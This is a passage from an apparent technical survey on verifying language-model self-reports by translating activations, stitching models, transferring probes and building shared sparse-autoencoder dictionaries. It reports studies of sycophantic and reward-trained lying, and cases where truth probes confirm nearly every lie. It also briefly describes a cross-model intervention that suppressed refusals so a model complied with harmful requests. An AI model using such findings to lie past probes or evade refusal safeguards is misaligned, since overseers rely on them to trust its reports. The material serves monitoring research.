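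The new test distinguished the image classifiers largely as hoped. Agreement fell gradually as the first network changed from an identical copy of the second to one with different starting weights, and then to one trained by a different method. For the network that relied on the coloured pixel, agreement quickly fell to chance. The test also greatly reduced T's use of pixel clues that neither network had encountered in training. Adding the artificial images did not help when T was fitted to the correct labels, because those labels contain no information about how g responds to the images.

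Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of true similarity to check these results against, and that they tested only image classifiers. Language models would need another way to construct the inputs, because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted slightly.

The test can also miss information that the reporter uses and the verifier ignores, which matters for self-reports. Suppose the reporter stores both the topic of a conversation and its own mood, while the verifier stores only the topic. Any two inputs that the reporter represents identically have the same topic, so the verifier represents them identically too. T can then drop the mood and still pass the test perfectly. The test does detect the opposite case, in which the verifier uses information the reporter ignores.

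Joining the models in the opposite direction would help, because a verifier that represents only the topic can't give the reporter's later layers information about the mood. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are functionally similar only if stitching works in both directions, and only for the task tested. For self-reports, that task would have to depend on the reporter's state. Otherwise, both joins could succeed without either model representing the mood.

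### Language models joined at the output

Gorbett and Jana's experiments, introduced in the section on coordinates, are an extreme form of stitching because the second model supplied only its output weights (its output head). Gorbett and Jana fitted the map to pairs of activations, so this was direct matching.

The correlation of 0.898 between text quality and matching tokens comes from 23 of the 34 pairs, those with larger models of at least 4 billion parameters. Pairs that joined Google's Gemma to another developer's model shared fewer than a quarter of their tokens and produced incoherent text. Two AI judges gave the successful pairs about 4 to 4.7 out of 10, compared with about 6.5 to 7 for large models on their own.

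Matching tokens didn't guarantee good text. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced poor text through the head of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, although both split text identically. Results also depended on which model supplied the head. Mistral-Nemo scored 4.13 through Qwen2.5-14B's head, but Qwen2.5-14B scored only 1.86 through Mistral-Nemo's.

On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% when its layers were joined to the head of Llama-3-8B. Llama scored 58% by itself and 48% through Qwen's head. Qwen's layers with Llama's head did better than Llama by itself, so Qwen's layers must have supplied the knowledge, and Llama's head mostly turned it into answers. Llama's ten-point loss may have come from the details of the fit or from the small number of questions, since Llama kept its full 58% when Gorbett and Jana joined the same models in a later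 experiment.

The later experiment varied the depth of the join:

| Layer from which the map takes activations | Qwen through Llama's head | Llama through Qwen's head |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter, half or three-quarters of the way up | 0% | 0% |
| One before the last | 67% | 0% |
| Last | 70% | 58% |

Gorbett and Jana conclude that linear compatibility arises only in the last one or two layers, and that it reflects a shared output space more than shared reasoning. But their method apparently sent the mapped activations straight to the output head, even from the middle layers, whereas ordinary stitching would first pass them through the second model's remaining layers. Output heads are trained on final-layer activations, so even a model's own middle-layer activations might produce nonsense if they skipped the remaining layers. The zeros therefore rule out reading middle layers directly through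 another model's head, but they don't show whether the middle layers themselves correspond.

Other work suggests that different models sometimes have compatible middle layers. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports faithful stitching between models of different sizes from the same family, which shared a tokenizer. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined language models to their own post-trained versions without any fitted layer, and every combination produced fluent text. These pairs are much more closely related than Qwen and Llama, so it remains an open question whether models from different developers have compatible middle layers.

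A map may also preserve some kinds of information better than others. Gorbett and Jana fitted maps between models that turn whole texts into vectors, using only Wikipedia articles and film reviews, and then tested the maps on other tasks. Accuracy at sorting news stories by topic was 71% to 86%, compared with about 92% for maps fitted to the news data. Accuracy at sorting questions by type was only 58% to 66%, compared with 94% to 97% for maps fitted to the questions. Developers would probably also fit a verifier's map to ordinary text, and a reporter's unusual internal states could be even further from that text than a new set of questions would be.

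### Reports about intermediate states

Joining two models at the last layer is a poor way to check a self-report, even when the join works perfectly. The reporter's last activation determines its next word. If the reporter is about to say "calm", that activation gives "calm" a high probability, and the other model's head will probably print "calm" too. This agreement doesn't confirm the report, because the second model's head would repeat the reporter's answer whether it was true or false.

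The evidence that could contradict the model's answer is often in earlier layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of an injection in Qwen that mostly disappeared in its last few layers, and Lindsey's aquarium signal in Opus 4.1 also faded by the last layers. A verifier therefore needs to read the layers where the state is present. When the two models come from different families, those are the layers where there is the least evidence that stitching works.

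Fluent text from a middle-layer join would not be enough either. In a test about the authorship of texts in *Represented but misread*, replacing a base model's first 8 layers with those of its fine-tuned version removed a distinction the base model had made, although the other 24 layers were unchanged. The joined models still wrote fluently. A state described in a self-report could disappear in the same way without making the verifier's text look any worse.

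Planting known states in the reporter would make a better test. Developers could fit T by direct matching on ordinary text, with no labels for the states they want to check. They would then inject a concept such as "bread" into the reporter before the join, run all the verifier's remaining layers, and see whether the verifier's output names the concept more often than in runs without an injection. Clues in the text could not explain a correct answer, and T would have had no labelled examples from which to learn an arbitrary match between the reporter's bread pattern and the word "bread".

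## Translating activations and carrying probes from one model to another

If developers already have a probe that detects alarm in the verifier, they can translate the reporter's activations into the verifier's coordinates and apply the probe there. Unlike model stitching, this doesn't require running the verifier's layers on the reporter's activations. Developers would need no labelled examples of alarm from the reporter, and the translation would only have to preserve information about alarm.

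### Fitting an alignment map

An alignment map turns the activations of one model (the source) into those of another (the target). To fit one, researchers start from paired, centred tables of activations like those behind the similarity scores, X for the source and Y for the target, and find the matrix W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error that direct matching minimises. The second discourages very large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The best W has an exact formula, in which I is the identity matrix:

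W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

If each source activation has 4,096 entries and there are only 1,000 rows, some W will usually reproduce Y almost exactly even when the two tables are unrelated. So the map can be tested only on texts that weren't used to fit it.

Pairing the rows is harder when the models split text differently. When no source token ended at the same character as the target token, Gorbett and Jana used the next source token to end. This can pair the target's "alarm" with the source's "alarmed", whose activation also reflects the "ed" that the target has not yet processed. Using only the last token of each prompt avoids this mismatch, because both models have then processed all the text. But checking a self-report about an earlier moment requires a map that also works in the middle of a text.

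Researchers must also pair the layers. A common rule pairs layers by relative depth, so layer 14 of a 28-layer model goes with layer 18 of a 36-layer model. Another rule pairs them by distance from the last layer.

Some researchers allow only rotations and reflections. They factor XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal matrices and Σ only stretches, and then drop the stretch:

R = UVᵀ

A rotation has about half as many free parameters as a general matrix of the same size, and it can't magnify noise in directions where activations vary little. But it can't correct for one model stretching a coordinate that the other doesn't.

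The squared error is lowest when the map predicts what the target would have computed from the same text, which is a problem when the two models differ. Suppose the reporter knows the capital of some country and the verifier doesn't. A map that minimised the error perfectly would turn the reporter's activation into the verifier's, which reflects the verifier's ignorance. A probe for uncertainty would then measure the verifier's uncertainty instead of the reporter's.

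A linear map treats planted states more predictably. If experimenters add a concept's direction v to the source activation x at strength α, the translation becomes

(x + αv)W = xW + αvW

The translation therefore turns the injection into the same direction, vW, for every text. Developers can check whether vW resembles the verifier's own direction for the concept. The fitting doesn't guarantee that it will, because ordinary texts may never have moved the reporter's activations far along v.

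### Anchors and unpaired embeddings

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, described each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs. With k anchors, the code for an activation h is

r(h) = (cos(h, a₁), …, cos(h, aₖ))

Here aᵢ is the same model's activation for anchor i, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two activations. Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's space does not change these angles. Models of different widths also get codes of the same length, so a probe trained on one model's codes can run on another's.

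The anchors determine what the code can represent. Suppose a planted state points at right angles to every anchor. Adding it to h changes none of the dot products and only makes h longer, so every cosine shrinks by the same factor. A probe could detect the change but couldn't distinguish alarm from any other state at right angles to the anchors.

Both approaches need texts that both models have processed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement with vec2vec, which translates text embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole text. It learns from two collections of embeddings that come from different texts. One network translates vectors through a shared space, while a second learns to distinguish the translations from genuine vectors. The first network learns to produce translations that the second can't easily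 distinguish.

Many wrong translations could produce a set of vectors that looks like the target model's. The training therefore also requires that a vector translated into the other model's space and back return to its starting point, and that translation preserve the similarities between vectors. But embedding models learn to capture what a text means, so success with them is only weak evidence that the method would work on the activation at a single token, and even weaker evidence that it would work for a state the text doesn't mention.

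### MATCHA and learned layer maps

Sudakov and colleagues compared several kinds of alignment map with their method, MATCHA, on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained the maps on about 1,000 varied prompts and tested them on 300 others.

MATCHA learns which source layers to combine for each target layer. Every target layer has a learned query vector, and every source layer produces a key vector from its activation on the current prompt. If Q holds the queries, K the keys and d their length, the weights are

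α = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

After the softmax, each target layer's weights are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying α by the table of source activations gives a weighted mixture for each target layer. All layers share one matrix and a small network, which then turn the mixtures into target activations.

Recall@1 measures how often the right target activation is the closest one to the translation. Guessing among 300 prompts would succeed 0.3% of the time. The researchers also trained linear probes on the target to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, picked the best layer, and applied that layer's probe to translated source activations. The probe's score is the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Each cell below gives the results for sources with the same number of layers as the target, with more layers, and with fewer.

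| Map | Recall@1 | AUC of the moved probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.833 / 0.847 / 0.808 | 0.683 / 0.658 / 0.693 |
| Relative depth, one shared map | 0.727 / 0.757 / 0.686 | 0.646 / 0.654 / 0.664 |
| Counting from the last layer | 0.716 / 0.759 / – | 0.647 / 0.634 / – |
| Relative depth, separate regressions | 0.541 / 0.617 / 0.627 | 0.589 / 0.605 / 0.601 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030 / 0.041 / 0.037 | 0.642 / 0.639 / 0.652 |

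Optimal transport estimates which parts of the two models correspond by finding the most efficient way to move one set of activations onto the other. The separate regressions may have done poorly because each had only about 1,000 prompts as training data.

Learning the layer weights raised Recall@1 by 9 to 12 percentage points over pairing layers by relative depth, with the largest gains between model families. Sudakov and colleagues suggest that the correspondence between layers depends on the input, since versions with fixed weights did worse on average. The full method gave the best next-token agreement for 21 of the 42 pairs, but a fixed version that used each pair's average weights was best for 12.

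The probe results are much weaker. MATCHA improved the AUC by only 0.004 to 0.037 over relative depth, and even at an AUC of 0.693, the probe misorders about three in ten pairs of right and wrong answers. Trivia errors may be hard to detect in any model, so a fair assessment would compare the moved probe with one trained directly on the source model. Different models tend to get the same obscure questions wrong, so a moved probe could beat chance by detecting that a question is hard rather than whether the source model can answer it.

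The researchers also tested whether the maps could transfer an intervention between models. They translated an activation from the source model to the target, added the target's direction for suppressing refusals, translated the resulting change back, and injected it into the source. The source complied with harmful requests far more often with MATCHA than with the other maps. This is better evidence than the probe scores that a map can affect something the source model uses. But refusal is an unusually strong direction, and a mood or a doubt might not be preserved as well when translated there and back.

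### Why retrieval, probes and text generation disagree

Optimal transport almost never retrieved the right activation, yet its moved probe did better than that of the separate regressions, which retrieved the right one more than half the time. Some algebra shows how this can happen. Let y be the right target activation and e the map's error, so that the map outputs y + e. For the activation y′ of some other prompt,

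‖y + e − y′‖² − ‖e‖² = ‖y − y′‖² + 2e·(y − y′)

Retrieval succeeds when this expression is positive for every other prompt. If the error is unrelated to the differences between prompts, the last term is small, so retrieval succeeds even when the error is larger than the distance between the prompts.

A linear probe with weights w computes

w·(y + e) = w·y + w·e

Translation error affects the probe's output only through the part that lies along w, the probe's direction. A map with large overall error can therefore still work well with the probe. Even a map that retrieves every prompt can lose the information about alarm if its errors lie along the alarm direction.

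Generating text is far more demanding. The right token must score higher than tens of thousands of others at every step, and each mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues. MATCHA's translations retrieved the right activation more than 80% of the time, but the overlap between the five most likely next tokens was equivalent to sharing only about three of the five.

MATCHA's success across whole stacks of layers is thus compatible with the failure of Gorbett and Jana's linear maps at middle layers, where the researchers tried to generate text while skipping the target's remaining layers. Two models' middle layers can correspond closely enough for retrieval or for a probe, but not closely enough to produce fluent text. The error that matters to a verifier is the error along the direction of the state in question, which a developer can measure with planted states.

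### Truth-related heads in related and unrelated models

A probe might need no translation if the two models share an ancestor. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truth Stays in the Family* with attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens. They trained a separate probe on each head's output at the end of an answer to tell whether the answer fitted the supplied context or was a hallucination. They called the probe's accuracy the head's Truth Score.

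They then correlated these scores, head by head, between language models and versions that other developers had trained to handle images. Within a family, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.98. Between Vicuna, a chat model based on Llama, and the image-handling versions of it, the correlation was 0.51 to 0.64 when the scores came from different datasets. Further training changed the attention heads' weights by only about 0.03 on average, compared with a difference of about 1.01 between Vicuna and the unrelated model Mistral.

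Choi and colleagues scored the heads in a text-only model, then strengthened the high-scoring ones in a medical image model built from it. Accuracy on 500 questions about lung scans rose from 48.8% to 55.0%.

The raw correlation between Vicuna and Mistral was only 0.10. Choi and colleagues then fitted a rotation to the two models' probe weights and used Vicuna's rotated probes to compute scores on Mistral. These scores correlated with Mistral's own at 0.31, raising the shared variance from about 1% to about 10%. The researchers conclude that the families partly share this structure but express it in different coordinates.

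There are reasons to read both numbers cautiously. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 5 in one model has no natural counterpart in an independently trained model. Comparing heads by number would give a low correlation even if both models had equally good truth-related heads, and a rotation within heads doesn't fix the numbering. The rotation also used Mistral's own probes, so part of the improvement may come from the fitting. Shuffling the heads before fitting would show how much. A verifier that used this method would still need labelled examples from the reporter, which translation was supposed to make unnecessary.

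### A second model reading the same text

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) report a stronger cross-model result without translating any activations. They studied five models that write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, and counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Probes on a model's activations identified important steps with at least 80% accuracy, even before the model had written the steps that followed.

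The cross-model test ran one model's reasoning through a second model and trained a new probe on the second model's activations, using the labels from the first model. The new probe was as accurate as the original and classified most steps the same way. A probe on a model with random weights did worse.

Since the second model had received only the text, the text must contain most of what the probe needs. Yet when the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the steps from the same text, it was right at most 60% of the time. Gemini had no labelled examples to learn from, which probably explains some of the gap. A developer could use a probe on a second model to check the claim "this step mattered to my answer" without access to the reporter's activations. This would not work for an injected concept that leaves no trace in the text.

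Clues in the text can also make a transferred probe look better than it is. In *Rift*, a small study of models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, Nyoma (2026) trained probes for instructed lying on relative representations with 48 anchors. The probes had an average AUC of 0.933 when transferred between three model families, but the prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, the AUC for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, while transfer to and from Phi-3 collapsed or reversed. The padding itself disturbed Phi-3's activations more than the other models', so it is unclear whether length explained the original result. A verifier's developers should match features such as length before they fit the probe, not only when they test it.

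### What a truth probe measures

Even a perfect translation can't fix a probe that measures the wrong thing in its original model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The researchers then tested the probes on two kinds of lying that depend on what the user wants.

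To collect sycophantic lies, they recorded the model's answers to science questions, asked again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to agree. In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as the lie. The factual probes had an AUC of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. A true statement in a dishonest role may not really be a lie, but the sycophancy result doesn't depend on that label.

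A self-report can be sycophantic too. If a user says the model seems calm, the model may agree because the user said so. A probe trained on facts such as the boiling point of water might well miss this kind of sycophancy.

Ying and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. They conclude that a model has some truth directions that work broadly and others that work only for particular kinds of truth. Training on one kind tends to find a mixture. They could predict almost exactly how well a probe would carry over to new data (R² = 0.98) from a weighted cosine between its weights w_A and those of a probe trained on the new data, w_B:

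w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Σ is the covariance of the activations in the new data, so the expression equals the correlation between the two probes' outputs on that data. The ordinary cosine, which doesn't account for how the activations vary, was a much weaker predictor (R² = 0.56). The better measure requires a probe trained on the new kind of lie, so it can explain a failure but can't predict one on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

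Further training can also change what a probe detects within one model family. Probes trained on facts detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.74 in the base version and 0.59 in the chat version. The inheritance that Choi and colleagues found therefore doesn't guarantee that every truth probe can be safely carried from a base model to its chat version.

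*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a more basic ambiguity. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model's task is to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with letters whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the next letter.

Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial. A probe trained on ally trials to read the bit then had an AUC of 0.006 on rival trials at the last layer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden or discarded the truth.

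On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same. The training examples therefore can't determine which of the two the probe has learned to detect, an ambiguity that Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. On rival trials the two are opposites, so for any probe trained on ally trials

AUC for the true bit + AUC for the prescribed answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 when measured against the truth scores 0.994 when measured against the prescribed answer, so a verifier that used it to check what the model told a rival would confirm nearly every lie.

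Testing the probe on additional honest examples would not expose this. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted under one system prompt with a new probe fitted under a different prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials under the second prompt, but on rival trials under that prompt, the older probe had an AUC of 0.986 and the new one 0.080. The older probe is not always better, however. When Jayabahu applied probes from the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, while newly fitted probes reached 1.000.

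The probe trained on both kinds of trial also has limits. It had about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model they haven't yet caught lying. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have read a stored copy of the prompt rather than a belief. The version with two numbers partly addresses this, because the bit became readable only after layer 16, by which point the model had presumably worked it out. Adding the probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the model may not use that direction to produce its answers.

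The same ambiguity could easily arise with self-reports. Suppose developers train a calm-or-alarm probe on examples in which the model describes itself correctly. The model's state and the word it is about to say then match in every example, so the probe may learn to predict the word instead of the state. Such a probe would confirm false reports as readily as true ones, and it would keep this fault when an alignment map carried it to other models.

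Developers can prevent this by including examples in which the state and the report differ. They can take some from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, where Qwen denied injections, and from Ferrara's, where models almost never named the injected pain. They equally need false reports of absent states, which they can get by instructing the model to claim alarm when nothing has alarmed it. The instruction itself may make the model represent alarm, so the probe also needs examples that give the same instruction with and without the planted state.

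## Building one dictionary of concepts for several models

A sparse autoencoder can show which of many thousands of concepts are active in a model at once, and nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand. A probe built to detect calm and alarm, by contrast, can't show that the concept of bread is active. If the reporter and the verifier shared a dictionary of concepts, developers could work out what an entry means in the verifier and then look for it in the reporter.

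### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder gives an activation x a score for every feature in the list, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from the few features with the highest scores. A common version is

z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each row of W_enc computes one feature's score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so x̂ is b plus a weighted sum of at most k directions. Both b and c are learned offsets. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖². Some versions replace the fixed k with a penalty that grows with the scores, which tends to reduce the number of features used at once.

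The list of features is usually much longer than the activation. For example, an activation of 2,048 numbers may be described with a list of 32,768 features. Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference when only a few concepts are active at once. Researchers or a language model name each feature by looking for what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common.

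Features could solve the problem of rotated coordinates. In the earlier example, model A stores calm as (2, 0) and its rotated copy B stores it as (0, 2). A dictionary for A could use the direction (1, 0) for calm and (0, 1) for alarm, and a dictionary for B could use (0, 1) for calm and (−1, 0) for alarm. Calm then gets a score of 2 and alarm gets 0 in both models. Rotating a dictionary along with its model leaves every score unchanged. But this only helps if both dictionaries contain the same features and someone knows which entries correspond.

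### Why separate dictionaries don't match

Even two dictionaries for the same model can differ considerably. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same texts in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both pairings. By this measure, the dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%.

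Training more dictionaries helped surprisingly little. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these features weren't noise. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active, but its cosine similarity to its matched feature in the other dictionary was only 0.10.

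A dictionary can also achieve good reconstruction without finding a stable set of features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the 500-million-token run, but only 2% of the features matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Ghosh and colleagues also discuss later work in which the unstable features added little to reconstruction and lay in regions of the space that recurred between runs. Perhaps one run divides a region into "bread" and "cake" while another divides it into "baking" and "dessert". If so, the model's information about bread would be the same in both cases, but a verifier searching for a bread feature would find one only in the first dictionary.

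Matching features between different models is harder still. For *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained separate dictionaries on four language models and matched each feature to the most correlated feature in another model. The median correlation was only about 0.43 to 0.45, depending on the texts, even though several features could share the same match. About a third of features had a correlation above 0.5. Two dictionaries for the same model, matched the same way, had a median correlation of 0.77.

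### Training one dictionary on several models

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning one list of features for several models from the start. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. Each model m has its own encoder and decoder, but all the encoders contribute to one set of scores f:

f = ReLU(Σ W_encᵐ xₘ + c)

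x̂ₘ = W_decᵐ f + bₘ

Training minimises the reconstruction error summed over the models, plus a penalty, λ Σᵢ fᵢ Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖, where fᵢ is feature i's score and dᵢᵐ is its direction in model m. A feature therefore has the same number i and score fᵢ in every model, but its direction can differ between models.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each model, with between four and five thousand features in each model-specific group. Almost all the shared features had similar directions in both models, as one would expect from models so closely related, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions.

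A crosscoder is awkward for checking a self-report because it needs both models' activations and adds their contributions into one score for each feature. If a feature for bread has a high score, you can't tell from the score alone which model was representing bread.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on the activations of three vision models. At each step they picked one model at random, encoded its activations as feature scores, and used those scores to reconstruct the activations of all three. This encourages each feature to mean the same thing whichever model activates it. It worked best for the features that contributed most to reconstruction. On average, however, when one model activated a feature, both of the others activated it on the same part of the image only about 27% to 34% of the time.

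*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) forces every model to use the same features. It adds up all the models' scores for each feature and picks the k features with the highest totals. Each model keeps its own scores for those features, and training also requires one model's scores to reconstruct another's activations. On a measure of concept overlap that runs from 0 to 1, SPARC scored 0.80 and a universal sparse autoencoder scored 0.22.

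SPARC's score partly reflects the rule that the same features must be selected for every model. That rule could also hide the state a verifier needs to detect. Suppose only one feature can be selected, and an experimenter has injected "bread" into the reporter while it reads about the weather. In the reporter, bread has a value of 0.5 and weather 0.4. In the verifier, which reads the same text without an injection, bread has a value of 0 and weather 0.4. The values add up to 0.8 for weather and 0.5 for bread, so weather is selected for both models. If features were selected for the reporter separately, bread would be selected.

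### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues designed SharedSAE so that the dictionary would work for each model without the others. They trained it on the base versions of four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3.

Training starts by aligning the models' tokens. If one model treats "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", the method extends whichever stretch of text is shorter until all the models have covered the same characters. It then takes each model's activation at the end of the stretch. This avoids matching one model's activation for "alarm" with another's for "alarmed". About 93% of stretches needed only one token from each model.

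Each model has its own encoder, which scores the same 32,768 features, and its own decoder. To choose features jointly, the method divides each model's list of scores aₘ by its length before adding the lists up:

chosen features = the 128 highest entries of Σ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖

Without the division, a model with large activations would dominate the total. In an early test, Gemma supplied 93% of it. The division affects only the choice of features, so each model's original scores are still available for reconstruction. As in SPARC, each model's scores must reconstruct the other models' activations as well as its own.

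In half of the training steps, the 128 features are selected using only one randomly chosen model's activations. In a shorter experiment without these steps, the dictionary explained only 16% of the variance in Gemma's activations when those activations alone determined the features, compared with 73% when training included the steps.

In the final version, with each model choosing alone, the shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average. Separate dictionaries explained 83.1%, so the shared dictionary kept 96.6% of their performance. The table also shows how strongly a feature's scores in one model correlated with its scores in another.

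| Method | Variance explained, choosing alone | Median correlation, choosing jointly | Median correlation, choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries, matched afterwards | 83.1% | – | 0.43–0.45 |
| SharedSAE | 80.3% | 0.90 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 61.3% | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 76.0% | – | 0.00 |

SPARC looks best when the models choose features jointly, but its median correlation falls to zero when they choose separately. SharedSAE's correlation of 0.785 is about 1.8 times that of the matched dictionaries, and it is the fairer figure because no other model influences the choice. The zeros exaggerate how badly the older methods failed, though. About a quarter of SPARC's features did agree between Gemma and each of the other models, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77, but rarely used features pulled the overall median down to zero. Ognev and colleagues also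 had to adapt both older methods from images to text, and they took the correlations from shorter training runs than the reconstruction scores.

Even when concepts are selected separately for each model, some of SharedSAE's agreement comes from training for it. In an early version, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70 when the researchers removed the requirement to reconstruct each model's activations from another's. Reassuringly, the final results hardly changed on Wikipedia articles, which were not in the dictionary's training data.

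On average, 59 of the 128 features active for a given token were the same in all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Those 59 features alone explained 72.5% of the variance in the activations. But more than half of each model's active features were inactive in at least one other model, and these could easily include a feature for a state that adds little to the activation.

### Whether descriptions carry over

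A shared dictionary would save a lot of work if a description written for one model also fitted the others. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 of the features and rated the descriptions on new text. One rating, clarity, measures how specific and unambiguous a description is, with a maximum of 1. Descriptions that scored at least 0.9 in one or more models averaged 0.85 across all four. When the researchers wrote a description from each model's examples and kept the clearest, the average clarity was 0.89.

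However, only 17% of the features had a description that reached 0.9 in any model, rising to 30% with four attempts. Separate dictionaries had similar problems, so the cause seems to be automatic descriptions in general rather than sharing a dictionary. A developer could still write better descriptions by hand for the few features a report depends on.

The models agreed less about what the features do. Clarity ratings correlated at 0.93 between models, but ratings of whether changing a feature produced the described behaviour correlated at only 0.37. The verifier's description of a feature is therefore decent evidence about what the feature responds to in the reporter, but weaker evidence about how it affects the reporter's answers.

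To add a reporter, developers can freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder and a decoder for the new model. Ognev and colleagues did this with the instruction-following version of Llama 3.2 1B and matched the reconstruction quality of a separate dictionary. An instruction-following model is useful here because a reporter has to answer questions, and the four original models had learned only to predict text.

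Another approach is to convert every model's activations to a common format, then train a single ordinary sparse autoencoder on them. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) did this with four models and kept the 32 strongest features for each input. The overlap between two models' lists was equivalent to about 24 of the 32 features. The overlap was no lower for pairs that included OLMo, which was not used to train the autoencoder.

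### Concepts found in only one model

A dictionary that rewards shared features has no obvious place for a concept that only the reporter has. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, gave such concepts a place of their own. They first project all the models' activations to the same width. One encoder then scores the features, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 divides each score between a shared dictionary and a private one for that model:

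x̂ₘ = (g ⊙ zₘ) D_shared + ((1 − g) ⊙ zₘ) Dₘ

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Unlike SharedSAE, this method gives a shared feature exactly the same direction for every model. On three vision models, the shared dictionary explained about 54% of the variance, and adding the private dictionaries raised this to 60%. The private dictionaries add little partly because training rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing as much as possible on its own. Zhu and Luo tested only vision models, so the split could be quite different for language models.

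Crosscoders have a similar bias, which *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains as a trade-off. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 and adds a penalty of 3 in each model where it is used. It then lowers the total loss by 2 if it is used in one model and by 4 if two models share it. When the dictionary has limited space, a one-model feature can compete only by being active more often, which it does by covering several unrelated things. In models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, one-model features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and were hard to interpret.

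Researchers usually find one-model features by comparing the lengths of a feature's two directions:

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 1 suggests that the feature belongs to model A, and a value near 0.5 suggests that it is shared. This test isn't fully reliable, because the penalty some crosscoders use can make shared features look specific to one model (*Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). A long direction also doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, which compares stages of a model's training, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore also estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's answers.

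Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, made the first such comparison between models from different families. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model and fixed those features' directions in the other model at zero, so a reserved feature no longer has to be useful for both models to be included. For Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they used 131,072 features and reserved 5% for each model.

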